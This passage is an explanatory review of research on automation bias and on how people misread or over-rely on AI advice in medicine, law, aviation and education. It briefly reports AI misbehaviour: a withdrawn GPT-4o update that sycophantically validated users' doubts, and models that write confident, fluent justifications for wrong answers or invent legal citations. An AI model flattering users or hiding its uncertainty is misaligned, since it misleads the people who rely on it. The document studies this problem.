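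Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the chosen exam questions right. Someone who knew how well GPT-3.5 did on ordinary exam questions might have looked overconfident in this test. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because the measure of discrimination doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

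In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of a model's explanations. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

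Length and confidence are reasonable cues to whether a person knows the answer, because someone who doesn't know usually hesitates or runs out of things to say. A language model can write a hundred fluent words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so users who rely on the same cues can be misled.

### From hard questions to easy ones

When a language model solves a hard problem, people assume it can also solve easier ones. That assumption is much less safe for a model than for a colleague, who can be trusted to add up a bill if she can solve differential equations.

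In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave people 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for the average person. But its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, and it did worse than people on the easy ones.

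Next, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, and 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. Everyone then saw whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, and could revise their prediction. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. The decline they expected was about half as steep as for a person, but they should not have expected any decline. Their opinion of ChatGPT rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

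Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience would correct this by having 117 people assign 60 tasks, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and see each result. Humans solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The participants then chose who should do a final 20 tasks, ten of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy tasks to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 successes. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to humans 10.1.

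For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of them still gave it all the tasks. For the other half, it was a nameless "black box", and only 15% did so. This suggests that a human-like presentation encourages people to apply human standards to an AI, though the difference is between about 20 people and nine. In this set-up, overuse led to 1.2 fewer successes, whereas refusing to use the AI would have led to 4.3 fewer.

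People can reject a good system for the same reason that they overuse a poor one, which is that they judge it as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually accurate. All the answers were equally useless, but some were errors a person might make and others were bizarre. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make a humanlike error by explaining where in the car to install one, or a bizarre error by recommending baby food. After seeing the bizarre errors, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones. It would make sense to avoid a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, but Dewey's bizarre errors were little guide to the quality of its other answers.

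These misjudgements can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When she sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, she trusts it with all her mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

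Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task to measure how people generalise. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw its response to another, and could then change the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change it, because people don't think a model's answer about a television comedy has any bearing on its arithmetic. When they did generalise, they were often wrong. Llama 2, for example, worked out a quantity in economics but failed a basic sum.

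Their best-known finding, that GPT-4 did worst of eight models when the scoring penalized errors heavily, deserves some doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. Each figure rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on a statistical model of what people would have believed, so a gap this small could be chance. With errors penalized this heavily, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt the wrong answers, not how many there are. GPT-4 made fewer errors than Alpaca, but people would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

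*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Newer models rarely fail at simple arithmetic, so the specific failures used in these experiments are out of date. But assuming that a model can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones will still mislead people wherever the model fails at tasks a person would get right.

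### What gets lost in a conversation

The researchers chose the questions in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, users have to describe their own problems and may leave out the fact that matters.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

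The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

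The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The drop of about 26 percentage points between the first stage and the second was partly due to what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

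The larger loss, of at least 34 points on average, came after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. People without medical training had little basis for telling the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. Two participants said the chatbot's manner influenced their choice, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

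The participants were acting out scenarios, so they felt none of a real patient's fear or pain and couldn't check for symptoms such as a stiff neck. The models date from 2024. Current ones would probably do better when given the full scenario, but there is little room for improvement because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers.

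### Agreement taken for confirmation

Several people in the trial mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A question like that contains the user's theory, so a chatbot that agrees may only be repeating the theory.

Long before chatbots, people tended to test their ideas by trying cases that fit them. In an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, students saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers go up. A student who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will probably try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and feel surer of a wrong theory. Only six of the 29 students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects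 of cognitive biases on interpretation*, attribute such results to this "positive test strategy", in which people neglect cases that could refute their idea.

Wason's students could trust the answers they got. One who tried 1, 2, 10 would learn that the numbers need not be even. An agreeable chatbot may endorse a user's theory whatever the user tries, so testing the theory may not reveal that it is wrong. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 validated users' doubts in this way.

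A model's agreement is weaker evidence the more often it also agrees with people who are wrong. Suppose a user thinks her theory has a 50% chance of being right, and the model agrees with 95% of correct theories. If it also agrees with 20% of wrong ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to 83%. If it agrees with 80% of wrong ones, her confidence should rise to only 54%. These percentages are invented, but a real user would see the same reply in both cases and has no way to find out the true percentages for her own question.

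She could learn more by keeping her theory to herself and seeing whether the model suggests it. One participant in the Oxford trial seems to have done something similar: they withheld some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

### Invented cases in court

Public court records contain many examples of lawyers and litigants misreading chatbot output. When a chatbot invents a precedent, it typically supplies the names of the parties, a court and a year. In a document written by a person, such details suggest that somebody has looked the case up. A lawyer may also assume that a tool able to draft a persuasive argument can handle the easier task of copying out a citation. If she asked for cases that support her position, the invented ones will also seem to confirm it.

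Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398. The software vendor Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day since the start of 2026.

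This count shows that invented citations keep reaching judges, some of them from people whose job is to check sources. It can't show how often people misread AI output, because nobody has counted the filings that people prepared with AI and got right. The rise could come from more errors, more use of AI or more alert judges. Charlotin generally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and discussed it more than in passing, so fake citations that nobody noticed are missing. He also includes a few cases in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

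Of 50 database entries dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Three of the lawyers' entries list a professional research product, LexisNexis or CoCounsel, as the tool. Such products usually look up real documents before answering, so lawyers may think they are safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17–33% of such products' answers.

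One of the 50 entries, from Georgia, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A second professional failed to stop the error, as in the invented case of the engineer whose colleague signed without looking.

Court decisions seldom establish what a lawyer believed at the time. Some lawyers probably misread the citations as reliable after a glance, but others may never have looked at them, which is a failure to check rather than a misreading. Lawyers' own explanations don't always help. One in New York said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame.

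### Is it the user's error or the model's?

Users have a good excuse for misreading a model that sounds certain when it is wrong. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that models often give no sign that they have made something up. A true citation and a false one look the same to users, so telling them to be more careful is no more promising than it was with Chapanis's pilots in 1942.

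The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this defence. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations did not reflect this difference. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so models learn to write them. And once a model has given an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, much as people justify a choice they have already made. Either way, the user lacks information that the developer could have provided.

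On this view, the remedy is for the model to express doubt when it assigns its answer a low probability. But that probability can be unreliable too. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reports a preregistered study in which models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model whose wording matched its probability would therefore still mislead people most on hard questions, where they most need help.

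Cossio describes hallucination as inevitable, citing a mathematical proof that every language model must give wrong answers to some questions. The proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to differ from the model's, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong in practice. It also counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it cannot show that a model has to sound certain when it is wrong.

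Better wording would also fail to prevent much of the misreading. The parents who gave up on Dewey did so because its errors seemed so strange. In the Oxford trial, patients who left out a symptom would have received an uncertain answer instead of a wrong one. That is an improvement, but they still would not have known what to add. If errors like these begin with users' expectations, designers need to change those expectations or make up for what users leave out. They could make the tool look less like a person, show users where it tends to fail, or have it prompt them for missing facts as a doctor does.

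Training could take users' inferences into account as well. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research group that studies the digital economy, a researcher suggests that developers should reward a model for the quality of its answers and also weigh each success or failure by what people will conclude from it, since some errors damage trust far more than others. Training would then penalize the bizarre errors that drove parents away from Dewey more heavily than ordinary ones. But this approach could also lead a developer to make a model's errors look more reasonable without making them rarer, which would keep users from leaving but make the errors harder to spot.

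Developers can't find these failures by testing the model alone. Bean and colleagues tried replacing human participants with a second model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

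## How often do people follow an AI's wrong advice?

A user who reads an output correctly may still follow it when it is wrong. In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how often this happens. Airliners by then carried computers that monitored the aircraft and alerted the crew to faults.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1998. Twenty-five experienced pilots flew a simulated airliner whose automation sometimes failed. In some failures, the computer carried out an instruction wrongly, such as a change of altitude, and gave no warning, although the instruments showed the error. The pilots missed about 55% of these errors. The computer also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, even though the other engine readings were normal and the pilots had said beforehand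 that such a message alone was not enough to conclude there was a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

All the pilots had the automation, so the experiment could not show how many failures they would have caught without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick added that comparison in 1999, with 80 students and a simpler flying task. Half of the students had an aid that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97%. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the instructions and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

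### Attention as the explanation

In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency and automation bias to how an operator with several tasks divides her attention. If the automation has been working well, checking it seems a poor use of time, so she checks less. Failures are rare, so this usually does no harm, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the less worthwhile checking seems. When the automation does fail, she misses the problem it didn't report or follows its wrong advice. If she notices the failure, she trusts the automation less and starts checking again.

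A 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh supports this account. People steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor at the same time. They caught roughly a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and roughly four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When supervising the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

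In later experiments by Manzey's group, some people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the readings that contradicted it. They had looked at the numbers without taking them in, perhaps because they already had an answer. So more time on the notes might not have helped the night-shift doctor, who had read "pneumonia" first.

Divided attention is a less convincing explanation for automation bias when someone has only one task. A pathologist studying a single image with an AI's estimate beside it has nothing else competing for her attention, yet researchers have found automation bias in such settings too. The difficulty of checking the output may matter as much as the number of tasks.

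### How to isolate the effect of wrong advice

A doctor who gives a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice might have given it anyway. To isolate automation bias, researchers compare answers given without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right without advice, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Comparing only the two groups with advice would give a gap of 25 points, but 10 of those come from the benefit of correct advice.

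In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the likely causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also displayed an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and showing the model's explanations did little to reduce the harm. Based on the figures without explanations, the harm would cancel out the benefit if about one case in five were of the kind the biased model got wrong (2.9 / 14.2).

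Averages like these combine people the AI corrected with people it misled. A stricter method records each person's answer before and after the advice and counts the correct answers that become wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which reported rates of 6–11% in several medical specialties.

AI advice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one only when the person was right and the AI was wrong. If that happened in 50 of 1,000 decisions, and people switched to the AI's answer in 20 of those 50, the rate is 2% of all decisions but 40% of the decisions where the advice could mislead them. The 40% is the human error probability. A hospital would use the 2% to estimate how many patients will be harmed.

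### Doctors and language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

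The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received sound recommendations from a language model with physicians who received flawed ones. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

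The 14-point gap is an average over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. But some of the gap is help that the second group missed, and the trial can't show how much because it had no group without AI. Even so, a 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice.

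The best recent data for the stricter count come from skin specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology exam questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table reconstructs all 736 decisions from the published counts.

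| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The second row shows the 48 cases where wrong advice could do harm, because the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases, or 35%, with a plausible range from 22% to 49%. Those 17 cases make up only 2.3% of all decisions. In total, physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, but the AI was right in six of those cases, so wrong advice cannot explain them.

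The third row shows the opposite error. In 61 cases, the AI gave the right answer and the physician did not adopt it. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so copying its answer every time would have beaten the physicians' 82.6% on this test. This result doesn't justify copying in general, because copying would lower physicians' scores on questions where the AI is weaker than they are.

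Chanda and colleagues decline to call the result automation bias because they reserve the term for people who accept nearly everything. These physicians resisted wrong advice about as often as they adopted correct advice (65% and 64%). Each of the 17 reversals would count as automation bias under the definition in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The two studies differ partly because they use different definitions, which is how similar figures can lead to a finding of automation bias in one and not in the other.

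Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in two of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so these figures do not establish that a plausible citation causes the error. A physician who was already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously.

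### Estimates under a microscope

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This figure determines whether a sample is suitable for some genetic tests. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common test.

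In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 created one. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 divided by all 560 judgements. The rate must be higher among only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong. If there had been 100 such cases, it would have been 38%.

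The AI still improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because a small change in an estimate, such as from 27% to 24%, can cross the threshold and turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group judged the images a second time without AI, so it is unknown how often their estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway. There is stronger evidence for the more general result that the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight in their final estimates as their own earlier one, and moved towards it even when it was worse than theirs. This is the anchoring that Vakali and Tantalaki describe among developers, measured here in users.

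Experiments need many cases of wrong advice to measure how often people follow it, but a good model in routine use gives much less. In the crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI that was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). Even if they had always followed its wrong advice, it could have made at most those 120 diagnoses wrong. With the AI, 477 diagnoses that had been wrong without it were right.

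The pathologists were right both times in another 4,327 cases, which leaves 460. If all of these ended in a wrong diagnosis, the AI had displayed the right one in at least 340 of them. In that case, these pathologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than they could have made by following bad advice. But Parasuraman and Manzey would expect people to stop checking a model that is right 98% of the time, so its few errors may be the hardest to catch.

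### When people set out to check

The physicians and pathologists used the AI to help them make a diagnosis. Other people have the job of checking the AI itself, such as contractors whom developers ask to judge a model's answers. They might do better, since their whole task is to look for errors.

In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew it was usually but not always right. For each participant, the model's own answer was right on three questions and wrong on one.

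Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer from the chatbot. On the 192 questions the chatbot had got wrong, they reached the right answer 72 times (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or did both.

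These participants had no outside sources and spent a median of seven minutes on a question. In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers researched 48 such questions, with about 20 minutes of web searching for each. They rated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after the research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the searches helped a little.

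Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a checker who verifies those may feel that she has verified the conclusion. Suppose each answer makes five claims, and one of the five is false whenever the conclusion is wrong. A checker who picks three claims at random will miss the false one in 40% of wrong answers. If she started out 75% confident and all three claims hold up, she can be 88% confident without bias. But she would find the false claim in the other 60% of wrong answers, so her average confidence across all wrong answers should fall. The freelancers' confidence rose, so either they checked the wrong claims or they gave too little weight to what they found.

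A third possibility is that the web misled them, since some of these questions are hard for anyone outside the field. Ten more people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer got 73% right. The freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers got 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also had a list of suggested things to look up. So the information was available, and seeing the AI's answers did not raise the score. But the comparison is weak, because the group without AI answers had only ten people, their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the researchers had not assigned them to it at random.

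### What changes the rate

Experience protects people to some extent. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience.

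| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These are the largest effects in the medical studies described here, and the design probably inflates them. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop reflects the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. Neighbouring categories on the rating scale are also close together, and a reader torn between two of them may reasonably follow the AI's suggestion. The difference between the three groups is still informative, because they all worked under the same conditions.

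The pathologists showed the same pattern, but more weakly. On a scale from 0 (ignores the AI) to 1 (adopts its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over fifteen. Only two of the 28 had under five years, so the estimate for the least experienced group is uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

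Experts also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly helped less experienced physicians but had no measurable benefit for specialists. Biased lists removed much of the gain. A hospital could avoid some errors by giving the tool only to specialists, but they need it least.

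**Time pressure** has a less consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds for half of the images. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but the experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it. The researchers suggest that time pressure made these errors worse, because they were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With only 19 errors in each group and a wide spread, this difference could easily be chance. Some earlier studies found that people rely on automation more when they are short of time, and others found that they rely on it less. A ten-second limit also differs from a long queue of patients, which a doctor can shorten by checking less.

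Raising the stakes has helped in some experiments but not in others. Mosier and her colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. When Skitka's group tried the same with students in 2000, those who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. In the second answer-checking experiment, some freelancers could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and they too grew more confident in wrong answers.

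None of these participants could hurt anyone, because no ethics committee would let researchers put wrong advice in real patients' records. Doctors may check advice more carefully when a life depends on it, but they may also have less time to do so than participants who came in specially to diagnose six patients.

Difficulty probably matters mainly because it makes an AI's advice harder to check. The medical education article reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. It also describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct support raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten", presumably meaning the odds, while wrong support made them less accurate than they were alone. Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though they might be expected to make checking easier. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark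 for AI second opinions, cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained errors.

### The evidence against a strong effect

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data. Several found automation bias, meaning that users trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of it. The findings conflicted even among studies of domain experts using the same type of system, one that recommends a single option and leaves the decision to the user.

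Ziadeh and Knoche blame the contradictions on vague task descriptions, tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with intended users. This criticism applies to some of the evidence above. The online participants in the first answer-checking experiment had no training in law or Lojban, and the researchers had chosen the questions for that reason. The participants had no knowledge of their own to check the model's answers against, so deferring to it was sensible. A contract lawyer who disagrees with a chatbot about contract law does have that knowledge, so an error rate from one group can't simply be applied to the other.

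Medical Economics, however, reports that about 75% of studies of "algorithm aversion" find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. The pathologists fit this pattern better than one would expect from the 7% figure. Rosbach and colleagues thought they were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, whether the AI was right or wrong.

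An American trial published in 2024 had a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six invented patients. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have missed some of that benefit because they relied on GPT-4 too little. They may have missed some because of how they asked their questions, since people in the Oxford trial also got less out of a model than it could produce from a full description.

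Experts can both follow an AI's wrong advice and reject its correct advice. In a single test, the dermatologists abandoned 17 correct answers for the AI's wrong ones and failed to adopt 61 of its correct answers. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have reduced the first number and increased the second.

### Does reliance grow and skill fade?

Complacency can develop within a single session. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, the difference between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. The trials of physicians with language models can't show what happens over months, because each participant had only about an hour with the cases. A doctor who has used a reliable model for a year may plausibly check it less than she did in the first week, or check it better because she has learned where it fails, but both possibilities are conjecture.

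A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some evidence on whether using an AI affects doctors' skill over a longer period. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

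The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused it. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the period before the AI was introduced and 1,382 in the period after, including 734 done with AI. With more work, doctors may have looked less carefully. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the rate before its introduction. If doctors' dependence on the AI were the only change, the rate with AI should not have fallen. Skill loss may well be part of the explanation, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also fit these figures.

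*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* calls losing a skill "deskilling" and never acquiring it "never-skilling". It uses a third term, "mis-skilling", for when a trainee learns the AI's errors as if they were correct. It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. The study shows that these students were vulnerable at the time, but not that AI had made them so, because they might have missed the same errors in a textbook.

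The clearest measurement of never-skilling comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish pupils, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Some of the pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers. A trainee radiologist who reads every scan with an AI's assessment beside it could fall behind in the same way, but she would also have senior colleagues to question her and years to catch up.

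## Can a user's chance of error be calculated when an AI gives advice?

A hospital about to buy an AI adviser would want to know how often its own doctors will make errors with it, but published experiments give error rates for other people, models and cases. Several researchers have tried to predict such rates by extending human reliability analysis to people who work with AI advice.

### Where the existing methods run into trouble

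Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe three difficulties, starting with how to fit an AI into a method that has no category for it. In SPAR-H, an analyst could treat the AI as software, which counts as part of the operator's equipment and displays, or say that it makes the task more complex, or that the operators have too little training to use it. The choice matters because each factor has its own multipliers. For a diagnosis with a nominal error probability of 0.01, SPAR-H gives 0.02 if the AI makes the task moderately complex, 0.1 if it counts as a poor interface and 0.5 if it counts as a misleading one. Nobody set these multipliers with an AI adviser in mind, so Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors. Even those might not last, because any analysis of an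 AI that keeps learning is soon out of date.

AI also changes the operator's job from running a system to supervising an AI that runs it or recommends what to do. HRA methods can deal with supervision, but Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about how well people will perform when they almost never have to act. As the AI improves, the operator trusts it more, reacts more slowly and becomes less likely to take over, until she is only nominally in charge. A single probability can't describe this gradual change. Automation can also add work at a bad moment. The airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger complained that a late runway change now means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could work things out faster by himself.

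The third difficulty is indirect effects. Users have to relearn a system that keeps changing, and their employer may need fewer of them. Sullenberger also said that airline pilots had fallen in public esteem from one step below an astronaut to one step above a bus driver. SPAR-H has no multiplier for lost status, though an analyst may suspect that people who feel demoted take less care.

All this concerns prediction. Skogstad and colleagues consider analysis much more straightforward after an accident, when the analyst knows what the AI displayed and what the people did.

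### New failures or old ones?

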